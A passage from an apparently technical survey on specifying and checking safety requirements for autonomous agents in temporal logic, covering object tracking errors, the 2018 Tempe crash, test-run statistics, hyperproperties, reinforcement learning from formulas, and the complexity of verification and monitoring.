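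Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the formula on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. An image classifier labelled the objects, and the researchers attached the identifiers by hand. The table lists the classes of two objects and the left and right edges of their bounding boxes in pixels.

| Frame | Time (s) | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cyclist, 479–690 | pedestrian, 522–632 |
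| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist, 493–699 | pedestrian, 877–972 |
| 2 | 0.08 | pedestrian, 511–724 | pedestrian, 911–1001 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist, 493–705 | pedestrian, 541–649 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian, 551–658 | not present |
| 5 | 0.20 | cyclist, 506–695 | pedestrian, 552–669 |

The formula is false because object 2's label changes from cyclist to pedestrian in frame 2. Its box hardly moves, so the classifier changed its output for the same person. The change in frame 4 looks similar in the formula but probably has another cause. Object 2's box in that frame nearly matches object 3's box in the frames before and after, which suggests that the identifier "2" was assigned to the wrong person.

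Object 3 has a worse identity problem, which the requirement about classes doesn't detect. Its box jumps 355 pixels to the right between frames 0 and 1, which are 0.04 seconds apart. The identifier has evidently passed from one pedestrian to another, so the class stays the same. A requirement that each object's box in one frame overlap its box in the next would catch the jump, and it can be written in STPL but not in TQTL.

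These formulas assume that each object has a unique identifier. When reliable identifiers aren't available, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest treating two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. This cannot work for the requirement about classes, because a change of class would make the detections count as different objects. Dropping the condition on classes doesn't help much either, because in frame 0 the pedestrian's box lies entirely inside the cyclist's, so overlap alone would treat the two people as one.

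### The Tempe crash

Hekmatnejad and colleagues motivate their requirement with a fatal crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never predicted her path correctly. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the system recorded:

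| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown | static, partly in the car's path |

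The reclassifications mattered because whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its motion. It therefore treated the woman as stationary after each change. If the class then stayed the same, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would, rather than cross in front of the car.

The requirement to keep a class would have been violated 5.2 seconds before the impact, when "vehicle" became "other". This assumes that the first radar and lidar detections, at 5.6 and 5.2 seconds, share an identifier. If they count as different objects, the lidar object got its class after exactly one second, just in time, and the violation came when the class began to alternate. A tracker that issued a new identifier with every new class would have hidden the alternation, because no object would have changed class.

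The requirement tests only whether the class stays the same, so a separate requirement has to test whether the class is correct. If the system had classified the woman as a vehicle for all 5.6 seconds, it would have met the first requirement and probably still predicted that she would continue along the left lane.

The domain of the avoidance rule also contributed to the crash. The woman was among the detected objects from the start, but the software considered a static object a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The rule "avoid every possible obstacle" therefore did not cover her until about 1.5 seconds before the impact. By then, the car had travelled roughly 80 m at 45 mph since first detecting her. It needed about 29 m to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software allowed, plus the distance it would cover while the braking force built up.

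Some causes of the crash fall outside any requirement on classification. The NTSB found that the operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before impact. The system was not designed to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision it could no longer avoid. The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators and its safety culture.

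### Objects that nobody detected

In Tempe the sensors detected the pedestrian. If they had missed her, a requirement over detected objects would have placed no condition on how the car treated her. When a detector reports nothing, every formula of the form "for every detected object..." is true. A better detector can even make a true formula false, although the vehicle drives exactly as before.

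Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects. Their logic can reveal some failures of this assumption. One formula requires every newly detected object to appear in the next two frames, if these fall within a second. On the KITTI frames it is false because object 4, a pedestrian, is missing from frames 1 and 2. Judging by the boxes, however, that pedestrian is still in the picture under the identifier "3", and the person who vanished is the original object 3. The formula doesn't detect that disappearance because the identifier "3" is still present. A person whom the detector never found would not affect whether the formula is true.

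A requirement can catch pedestrians that the detector missed entirely only if its quantifier ranges over something other than the detector's output. In a simulator or a hand-labelled recording, one can write "for every real pedestrian p there is some detected object d at the same place". One can also quantify over places, for example by requiring that every point within the car's braking distance be free. This is safer if "free" means that sensor measurements show the point to be empty. If it only means that no detected object is there, the requirement can still be satisfied when a missed pedestrian is standing at that point.

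Vehicles can also enlarge the domain by sharing what they see. Saz and colleagues tested this with 152 first-order rules from the California Driver Handbook. One of them requires a vehicle to stop if there is a pedestrian in the intersection:

∀x (vehicle(x) ∧ ∃y (pedestrian(y) ∧ in-intersection(x, y)) → stop(x))

If a truck hides the pedestrian, the car's own facts provide no value for y, and the rule gives no instruction to stop. In the experiments, simulated cars sent facts to a roadside computer, which combined them, applied the rules and sent conclusions back. A language model in each car then chose the driving action. Nine of the ten scenarios allowed at most 25 facts, and the other allowed at most 40.

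There were no collisions when the cars and the roadside computer chose the facts that most reduced uncertainty about the rules, but at least one in every scenario when they chose facts at random. The results by scenario add up to 22 collisions, although the paper's text gives a total of 16. Both conditions used the same rules, so the difference came from which facts were available when applying them. The cars received written descriptions of what was in their line of sight, so the experiment covers hidden objects and limited communication but not objects that a detector misses in plain view.

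## From one trajectory to everything an agent might do

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trajectory, but a safety requirement concerns the agent, which may take a different trajectory each time it starts. An engineer therefore has to decide whether the formula must hold for all trajectories, at least one, a large enough share, or all those that can arise from a limited set of disturbances.

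Suppose a robot collides only if its distance sensor is off by more than 0.3 m at a critical moment, which happens in one run in 1,000.

| Requirement | Does the robot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every run avoids collisions | no |
| At least one run avoids collisions | yes |
| A run avoids collisions with probability at least 99.5% | yes |
| A run avoids collisions with probability at least 99.99% | no |
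| Every run with sensor errors of up to 0.2 m avoids collisions | yes |
| Every run with sensor errors of up to 0.5 m avoids collisions | no |

An attacker who could add a 0.5 m error at the right moment could cause a collision in every run, although random errors cause collisions in only 0.1% of runs.

A single trajectory always satisfies either a formula or its negation, but an agent with many possible trajectories may satisfy neither on all of them. If a robot collides in some runs but not others, "every run avoids collisions" and "every run contains a collision" are both false.

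### Every path and some path

When computer scientists say that a system satisfies an LTL formula, they usually mean that all its possible trajectories do, however unlikely. This can be too strict. Suppose a robot keeps pushing a sticking door, and each push succeeds with probability ½. The robot eventually gets through with probability 1, but a trajectory in which every push fails is possible, so the system does not satisfy "eventually through the door".

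Other requirements are about what the agent could still do. Sogokon and colleagues give the example "it is always possible for the robot to reach D", where D is a place in a building. In CTL this is AG EF D, meaning that from every state on every path, some path leads to D.

LTL cannot express this requirement. Suppose one robot can wait in the corridor or enter D at any moment, and a second robot can only wait. AG EF D is true of the first robot and false of the second. The second robot's only trajectory, waiting forever, is also possible for the first, so any LTL formula that holds on all the first robot's trajectories also holds on the second's. Conversely, CTL cannot express the LTL formula FG D, "arrive at D and stay". CTL*, a larger logic, can express both.

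A requirement with E guarantees only that an option exists. For example, a car that never brakes can satisfy AG EF stopped, as long as it always remains possible for the car to stop.

### What 1,000 runs without a violation show

Aviation standards often state acceptable risk as a rate, such as deaths per 100,000 flight hours. For an agent, the corresponding requirement is that the probability of violating the formula stays below some bound.

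Test runs can support such a claim. If each run violates the formula with probability r, then N independent runs all satisfy it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For r = 0.3% and N = 1,000, this is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it is lower for higher r. After 1,000 runs without a violation, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3%. The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound that is too low in at most 5% of tests.

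Statisticians call 3/N the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. The robot that collides in one run in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a collision. Bounding the rate at one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and at one in a million, about three million.

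*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of this bound to margins. If the smallest margin in 1,000 runs is 0.22 m, then with 95% confidence at least 99.7% of all runs have a margin of 0.22 m or more.

The bound depends on how the engineer chose the runs and the controller:

- **The test conditions must match those in use.** Suppose the tests draw starting positions at random, and the robot always collides from 0.2% of them. The bound of 0.3% is then correct, but a customer who always starts the robot from one of those positions will see a collision every time.
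- **The controller must be fixed before the test.** A controller with a violation rate of 0.3% passes 5% of the time. If an engineer tests 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.
- **The bound applies to runs of the tested length.** One-hour runs provide no evidence about the second hour.

If the conditions change by a limited amount, the old bound can still be useful. *SPoRt* (2025) multiplies it at each time step by a factor that reflects how far the changed system may depart from the tested one. With a factor of 1.01 per step, a bound of 0.3% becomes 0.8% after 100 steps and 43% after 500.

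An upper bound is also a poor basis for comparing controllers. Suppose controller A had no collisions in 300 runs and controller B had 15 in 3,000. The 95% upper bounds are 1% for A and about 0.8% for B, so B looks safer even though only B collided. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can lead to bad decisions later. They recommend a Bayesian estimate that explicitly includes what people already know about the risk.

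### Disturbances chosen by an opponent

The adversarial reading requires the formula to hold for every disturbance in a given set. Random tests are weak evidence that it does. If a disturbance can push a robot sideways by up to 1 cm at each of 100 steps, random pushes typically add up to about 6 cm, but an opponent who always pushes left can move it 1 m.

Krasowski and colleagues have to account for this difference in their training method. They start from a controller that evades a moving obstacle, add random changes to its commands, and test whether it stays safe. They then train an agent to choose its own changes, from the same range, so that the robot reaches its goal more efficiently. They test the trained agent again because its choices are systematic, and the first test covered only random ones.

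Proofs can cover a whole set of disturbances. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) considers controllers that use a neural network to interpret raw sensor data. The method adds random noise to the input many times and uses the median prediction. If an attacker changes the input by no more than the noise's standard deviation, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original predictions. A controller that is safe for every value in that range is therefore safe against any such attack.

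How large a set of perturbations to consider is a separate decision. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021) starts from a given controller and computes all the perturbations under which it still satisfies its requirement. The designer can then judge whether these include the ones that matter.

### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements cannot be checked one run at a time, even with access to every run. Take "secret data must not affect visible behaviour" and three programs with a secret input h and a visible output l, each of which is 0 or 1:

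- The first always outputs 0.
- The second always outputs 1.
- The third copies h to l.

Only the third program leaks the secret. It has two possible runs. The run with h = l = 0 is also a run of the program that always outputs 0, and the run with h = l = 1 is also a run of the program that always outputs 1. Any single-trajectory formula that accepts all runs of the two harmless programs therefore accepts both runs of the leaking one.

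*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named this more general kind of requirement a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable trajectories, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of trajectories. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's trajectories is one of those acceptable sets. A service level agreement that limits average response time is another example, since the average depends on many runs.

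Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL with variables for trajectories. In their logic, *HyperLTL*, out_π means that "out" is true in trajectory π. CTL* also has trajectory quantifiers, but it can refer to only one trajectory at a time. With one public input and one visible output, the secrecy requirement is:

∀π ∀π′: (in_π ↔ in_π′) → G (out_π ↔ out_π′)

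Any two runs that start with the same public input must have the same visible output in every state. The secret does not appear in the formula, so it can differ between the runs. Two runs are enough to prove a violation.

The formula covers only what "out" records. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero. The program changes no visible variable and satisfies the formula, but anyone who can time it learns the number. The formula is also too strict for a password checker, which has to reveal whether a password is correct, so Clarkson and colleagues add the condition that both runs agree on that result.

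A different secrecy requirement uses ∀π ∃π′. For every run, there must be another that looks the same from outside but has dummy data in place of the secrets. No finite collection of logs can show that an agent violates this requirement, because the matching run may be missing from the logs.

"A small change in the observation must not change the outcome" also compares runs, and *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2021) lists robustness requirements of this kind among its examples. Suppose a car decides at each step whether to brake, and let close(π, π′) mean that its distance measurements in the two runs differ by at most 1 cm at that step. An obvious formula is:

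∀π ∀π′: G close(π, π′) → G (brake_π ↔ brake_π′)

This formula misses the cases that matter most. If the car brakes in one run and not in the other, its measurements soon differ by more than 1 cm. "Always close" is then false, and the pair satisfies the formula. A better version uses W, or *weak until*, which is like U except that its second part need never become true:

∀π ∀π′: (brake_π ↔ brake_π′) W ¬close(π, π′)

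The decisions must now agree until the measurements differ by more than 1 cm. This version has the opposite problem, because if every distance can occur as a measurement, only a car whose first decision is always the same could satisfy the formula. If the car brakes at some distances but not at others, some measurements within 1 cm of each other lead to different decisions. A practical requirement has to leave out borderline measurements or limit how much a physical result, such as the car's stopping position, can differ between the two runs.

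### Learning a policy from a formula

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. The usual model of the environment is a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The agent does not know these probabilities.

A formula can take the place of hand-written rewards. The objective is then a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method:

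1. Translate the formula into an *automaton*, a machine that reads the labels of a trajectory and keeps track of progress.
2. Form the *product*, whose states are pairs of an environment state and an automaton state.
3. Attach rewards to the product's transitions so that a high total reward roughly corresponds to satisfying the formula.
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the product.

Suppose a robot must collect a parcel and then deliver it without a collision. The automaton has four states: no parcel yet, carrying, delivered and failed. At a junction, the robot may need to turn left before it has the parcel and right afterwards, so the correct action depends on both its position and the automaton state. With 100 positions, the product has 400 states.

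The automaton can be too large to be practical when the formula is complicated. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* replaces it with a neural network that predicts from the run so far whether the formula will be satisfied. The agent uses the network's internal features to track its progress. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* divides a task into stages and learns a policy for each. It gives a stage with success probability P the weight −log P, so the route with the lowest total weight is the most likely to succeed.

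The choice of rewards can change which policy is best. Most algorithms *discount* later rewards, so that reaching the goal at step k is worth γᵏ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a route that reaches the goal in one step with probability 60%, and otherwise never does, is worth 0.59. A second route that always reaches the goal after 100 steps is worth only 0.37. The learner picks the first route, although it fails 40% of the time. Raising γ helps here, but the problem returns if the second route is longer. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward avoids this for all transition probabilities. Rewards averaged over the whole run work for reaching a goal and for avoiding obstacles.

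Even the exact objective treats all failures alike. Suppose one policy succeeds in 96% of runs and collides in the other 4%, while another succeeds in 95% and stops short of the goal in the other 5%. Maximising the probability of "never hit anything and reach the goal" selects the first policy, even though all its failures are collisions. Krasowski and colleagues avoid this trade-off by testing safety separately from performance.

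Formulas that compare runs can also guide learning. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains a firefighter and a medic on a small grid. The medic has to stay within two cells of the firefighter and out of burning cells until the firefighter has dealt with them. The formula begins "for every firefighter trajectory there is a medic trajectory", so the medic's route can depend on the firefighter's. If both quantifiers were universal, every medic route would have to suit every firefighter route. *HypRL* replaces the existential quantifier with a function from firefighter trajectories to medic trajectories and uses margins as rewards. In the logic, this function takes the complete firefighter trajectory, including moves not yet made, whereas a real medic would have to know the firefighter's plan or react to what has happened so far.

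A policy still has to be checked after training. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) learn a small model of the environment and a simplified policy, which existing tools can verify. They also bound how far the model can differ from the real environment. The bound multiplies the model's one-step prediction error by γ/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 can lead to a difference of about 0.1 in the discounted probability of satisfying a formula. The guarantee applies only to the simplified policy, not to the original.

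### No number of samples is enough

A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, after a number of samples known in advance, its policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this guarantee is impossible for most LTL formulas.

The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions, each of which moves it out of g with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal h and action 2 leads to a dead end q. In the second, the actions are swapped. The task is F h, and an agent that always chooses the right action succeeds with probability 1.

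Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it cannot tell the environments apart and can only guess. The probability of seeing none in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in at least one of the environments the guess is then wrong at least half the time. Keeping the probability of failure below δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p). For δ = 5% this gives:

| p | Samples needed |
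|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 22 |
| 0.001 | at least 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | at least 2.3 million |

Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. The same environments show that avoidance, G ¬q, has the same problem as reaching. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for both kinds of requirement.

The bound from test runs remains valid because it applies to a fixed policy and runs of a fixed length. With p = 0.000001, an agent that always takes the wrong action has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs of 100 steps without reaching q. Few runs of 100 steps reach q, as the bound implies, but an agent that continues forever will reach q with probability 1.

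The result applies to every formula except the *finitary* ones, whose truth depends only on a fixed number of initial states. "Reach the goal within 1,000 steps" and "avoid collisions for 1,000 steps" are both finitary. A deadline inside an "always" does not by itself make a formula finitary. For example, "at every moment, reach a charger within 100 steps" is not finitary, because the robot has to keep doing it forever.

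A time limit works partly by reducing how much a wrong choice lowers the probability of reaching h. With p = 0.000001 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the right action reaches h with probability 0.1% and the wrong one with probability 0, so a learner that guesses wrongly is still within 0.1 percentage points of the best policy.

Yang and colleagues describe three other ways around the result. An algorithm can report the accuracy it has achieved, which may be no better than a guess. It can use a discounted or otherwise weakened objective. Or the engineer can supply facts about the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability.

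*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that guesses that probability in stages instead of needing to know it. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that the probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and learns a policy. If the assumption is correct, the policy is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Suppose the smallest probability is 0.001 and the best policy beats every other simple policy by at least 0.01. From stage 10 onwards, the assumption is correct and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between policies, so any policy within that error must be the best one. The chance that any of these stages produces a worse policy is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + ..., or about 0.2%.

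With probability 1, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. The approach extends to other LTL objectives because they reduce to reaching a set of states. This guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result, because that stage depends on the unknown probabilities and the user cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives sample guarantees for tasks that an agent must repeat forever under a constraint, if the learner can sample any action in any state. Yang and colleagues' result also applies to learners with that ability, so such a guarantee must depend on further facts about the environment or relax the objective.

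## What can be checked, and at what cost

An engineer who has a model of the agent, or a log of what it did, can use a program to check a formula directly. Four different tasks are called checking. Suppose a robot must satisfy G ¬collision ∧ F goal, and the only way to the goal is through a door that people open and close.

| Task | Question | Answer for the robot at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Does any trajectory satisfy the formula? | Yes. The door opens and the robot drives through. |
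| Verification | Do all trajectories of a given model satisfy it? | No, if the model allows the door to stay shut. |
| Synthesis | Can some controller satisfy it whatever people do with the door, and if so, which one? | No. Somebody can keep the door shut. |
| Monitoring | Does a particular trajectory satisfy it? | Yes, if the log of a finished run shows the goal and no collision. |

Satisfiability is a weak test, useful mainly for finding rules that contradict each other. Synthesis is much more demanding, partly because a controller cannot know the future. For example, the formula G (brake ↔ X pedestrian) requires a car to brake exactly when a pedestrian will step out in the next state. Many trajectories satisfy this formula, but no controller can guarantee that it holds.

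### Turning the formula into an automaton

For LTL, all four tasks can start from an automaton like the one for the parcel robot. Each of its states records what the rest of the trajectory still has to satisfy. Two equivalences separate the present from the future:

- G ¬collision is equivalent to ¬collision ∧ X G ¬collision.
- F goal is equivalent to goal ∨ X F goal.

If the current label doesn't contain "collision", then G ¬collision still has to hold from the next state on. If the label does contain it, the formula is false whatever follows. The automaton for avoidance therefore has two states:

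| Still required | After a label without "collision" | After a label with "collision" |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬collision | G ¬collision | false |
| false | false | false |

The automaton for G ¬collision accepts every trajectory that never leads to the state "false". The automaton for the full requirement needs three states: G ¬collision ∧ F goal at the start, G ¬collision once the robot has reached the goal, and false. On the robot's run along the line, this automaton stays in its first state until it reads {goal} at s5. An infinite trajectory must also eventually leave the first state, or the automaton would accept a robot that circles forever without reaching the goal.

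To test satisfiability, a program looks for an accepting path through the automaton. To verify a model, it combines the model with the automaton and looks for a path that violates the formula. To monitor a run, it feeds the run's labels to the automaton one by one.

Synthesis works backwards from situations that violate the requirement. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall, and at each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step before it moves. If it is one cell from the wall at speed 2, it will hit the wall even if it brakes, so the program marks that situation as lost. If it is three cells away at speed 3, braking leads to the situation just marked, so the program marks this one too. Once no more situations can be marked, a controller that avoids all the marked ones never hits the wall. If people or other vehicles also move, a situation is lost when they can cause a collision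 whatever the robot does.

### Costs for LTL

The complexity results below are for the worst case. A *PSPACE-complete* problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but all known algorithms can take exponential time.

| Task | Worst-case cost for LTL |
|---|---|
| Satisfiability | PSPACE-complete |
| Verification | PSPACE-complete, but for a fixed formula the time grows only in proportion to the model |
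| Synthesis | doubly exponential time |
| Monitoring a complete log | time proportional to formula length × log length |
| Monitoring an unfinished run, with final verdicts only | PSPACE-complete |

*A Survey on Temporal Logics* (Konur, 2010) credits the first two results to Sistla and Clarke, who also showed that satisfiability is only NP-complete for formulas whose temporal operators are all F and G, such as those for avoidance and reaching. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved the synthesis result in 1989. The monitoring results are in *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013).

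Safety formulas are usually short, so the size of the model matters more in verification. Five robots that can each be in 100 positions have 10 billion joint states.

Synthesis takes more computation because its automaton must be *deterministic*, with exactly one next state for each label. An automaton that allows several next states for the same label can be exponentially smaller, and a search program can try every option. But a controller has to act before later labels determine which option was right. Many robot planners therefore accept only a restricted class of formulas, called GR(1), for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states.

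Building the monitor is the computationally demanding part of checking an unfinished run. It happens once, before the run, and each new state then takes a single lookup. The work is wasted on a formula such as "keep returning to the charger", which no finite log can settle. Detecting such formulas in advance is also hard. According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), deciding whether an LTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-hard, and the best upper bound they give is exponential memory.

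### Why object quantifiers make satisfiability undecidable

Satisfiability of first-order temporal logic is *undecidable*: no program can give the right answer for every formula. The standard argument describes a computer as if it were a scene. The objects are the cells of the computer's memory tape, and each state of the trajectory is one step of its computation. A formula can then require the following:

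1. Every cell has exactly one next cell, no two cells have the same next cell, and the first cell is not next to any other. The tape therefore never ends or loops back.
2. The cells keep their order: ∀x ∀y (next(x, y) → G next(x, y)).
3. The contents change according to the computer's program. For example, if the machine reads a 1 in cell x, then in the next state x contains a 0 and the machine reads the cell after x.
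4. The machine eventually halts: F halt.

Some trajectory satisfies all four exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every machine whether it halts, so no program can decide satisfiability either.

The same construction rules out a complete proof system. If every valid formula had a proof, a program could go through all possible proofs and eventually find one for each machine that never halts. By also running the machine in parallel, the program would detect if it does halt. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

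The argument works only if the number of objects is unlimited. If a scene has at most 20 objects, expanding the quantifiers turns the formula into LTL, which is decidable, though the expanded formula may be much longer.

### The monodic restriction

Ian Hodkinson, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev found a way to keep some of the quantifiers. Their 2000 paper, listed on Hodkinson's page *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic*, introduced *monodic* formulas, in which every subformula that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. A variable is free in a subformula if its quantifier is outside that subformula. The tape construction breaks this rule in step 2, where both x and y are free in G next(x, y).

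The requirement that the hospital robot return every tray is monodic, because only t is free under G and F:

∀t G (collected(t) → F returned(t))

With several robots, the hospital may want whichever robot collects a tray to return that tray itself. This formula is not monodic, because both r and t are free in F returned(r, t):

∀r ∀t G (collected(r, t) → F returned(r, t))

The closest monodic version is ∀t G (∃r collected(r, t) → F ∃r returned(r, t)), which allows a different robot to return the tray.

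Other formulas break the rule as written but can be rewritten to follow it. In ∀a ∀b G ¬blocks(a, b), "no vehicle ever blocks another", two variables are free under G. If the set of vehicles is fixed, the formula is equivalent to G ∀a ∀b ¬blocks(a, b), which has no free variables under G.

Satisfiability is undecidable for monodic formulas in general, because they include every first-order formula without temporal operators, and first-order logic is already undecidable. It becomes decidable if the formulas contain at most two variables or only one-place predicates, but it is then EXPSPACE-complete, so checking it can require exponential memory. Konur reports that if the equality sign is allowed, no program can list all the valid monodic formulas, and that the same is true of formulas with a single variable and one function symbol. Writing a ≠ b to keep a vehicle from being compared with itself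 can therefore take a formula out of the decidable fragment.

*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* shows that these fragments remain EXPSPACE-complete even on finite trajectories, because a finite trajectory can still be arbitrarily long. If the user sets a maximum number of states, the complexity drops to NEXPTIME, so a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, though it may have to try very many.

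### Comparing numbers in different states

Many robot requirements involve numeric values rather than an unknown number of objects. *LTL modulo theories* replaces atomic propositions with formulas from a theory such as linear arithmetic, and these formulas can refer to a variable's next value. "The robot never reverses", which LTL cannot express, becomes G (next x ≥ x).

*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) studies this logic on finite trajectories. Satisfiability is undecidable in general, because constraints such as "next x = x + 1" turn variables into counters, and two counters can simulate any computer. If the underlying theory is decidable, satisfiability is still *semi-decidable*. A program can try longer and longer trajectories, using a solver to test whether suitable numbers exist. It will find a satisfying trajectory if there is one,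 but otherwise it may search forever.

Geatti and colleagues give an example that we can read as a robot and a person on a line. The robot starts at some x < 0 and never moves forward. The person starts at y = 1 and moves forward at every step. The formula requires this to continue until they meet, at x = y. They never will, but a simple search keeps adding steps. Geatti and colleagues' program also computes what the steps so far imply about the current positions, which is x < 0 and y > 1 after one step and again after two. Since the formula's remaining requirements are also the same, further steps cannot help, and the program stops searching.

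The search always ends if only finitely many different constraints can arise in this way. Geatti and colleagues prove this for five kinds of formula:

| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| No comparisons between states | G (gap > 2 × speed) |
| F and next as the only temporal operators | F (next x > x + 1) |
| Dependencies that reach back a bounded number of steps | G (next command is within 0.5 of the current reading) |
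| Repeated conditions that only compare variables with each other or with constants, over the rational numbers | G (next x ≥ x) |
| Repeated conditions about remainders, over the integers | (x and y leave the same remainder after division by 3) U (x > 42) |

A repeated condition is one under G or to the left of U. Users don't have to work out which of the five kinds of formula they have, because the same program handles them all and also searches for solutions to other formulas.

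### Verifying systems with any number of objects

If a model has finitely many states and the objects in each are known, a program can verify first-order formulas automatically. Bauer and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough to do this for their language. With an unlimited number of objects, people have to supply part of the proof, as Bozga and Sifakis did for a safety property about braking distances.

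*Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) describes a method that also covers liveness properties. Its main example is a group of programs that share a resource only one of them can use at a time. They take numbered tickets, like customers at a counter. If every program keeps getting turns to run, every waiting program should eventually get the resource:

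(∀x GF scheduled(x)) → ∀x G (waiting(x) → F critical(x))

The proof assumes that the property is false, so some program p waits forever from some moment on. The method then adds *timers* to the model, which count the steps until particular events, such as the start of p's endless wait or another program's next turn. A proof can use these numbers even though no real program could compute them. Every infinite run of the extended model violates the property, so it is enough to prove that no infinite run exists.

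To do this, the user defines a *rank* that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. For the tickets, it consists of four numbers, compared like the digits of a single number with the most significant first:

1. the number of steps until p's endless wait begins
2. the number of tickets to be served before p's
3. 1 if the resource is free and 0 if a program is using it
4. the number of steps until the next turn of the program whose ticket is being served

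When a program releases the resource, the third number rises but the second falls, so the rank as a whole falls. When a program takes the resource, the third number falls. In every other step after the wait has begun, the fourth number falls.

The user also supplies *invariants*, facts that hold in every reachable state, and the solver Z3 checks the proof. Z3 took 2 seconds for the tickets, which needed 20 invariants, and 101 seconds for Paxos, a protocol that lets computers agree on a value. Across 17 examples, the times ranged from 0.02 to 135 seconds. These times exclude the work people did to find the ranks and invariants, which probably took longer. All 17 examples are protocols and algorithms with discrete steps, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work for robots in continuous motion.

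### Why monitoring stays feasible

A satisfiability program has to consider every possible trajectory and every possible set of objects, while a monitor checks one finite trajectory whose objects are already in the log. For a log with 1,000 states and three trays, a program can check the tray requirement in about 3,000 updates by reading the log from the end and recording, for each tray, whether it is returned at the current state or later.

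A quantified formula can be checked against a log only if its quantifiers range over things in the log. Bauer and colleagues build this restriction into the language they developed for Android apps. It can express "for every number that was sent a text message in this state", but not "for every number that isn't in the contact list", because there is no end to such numbers. Even with this restriction, checking a finite log is PSPACE-complete, whereas for LTL it takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the log.

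Monitoring a run in progress is harder in two ways. The tray monitor must keep a record of every tray that is still out, so its memory can grow, whereas the automaton for an LTL formula has a fixed size. A first-order monitor also cannot always report a violation as soon as it becomes inevitable. After one state, X φ is certain to fail exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so a monitor that always detected this would decide satisfiability, which no algorithm can do for first-order formulas. Bauer and colleagues' monitor gives only correct verdicts, but it sometimes gives none when the outcome is already certain.

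### Measured run times

Hekmatnejad and colleagues used an ordinary laptop to test their monitor for STPL, the logic for detected objects, on recorded driving scenes with up to 24 objects per frame.

| Nested object variables | Time variable | Operations on image regions | 100 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 0.005 s | 0.008 s |
| 2 | yes | no | 2.76 s | 11.31 s |
| 2 | yes | yes | 16.32 s | 63.52 s |
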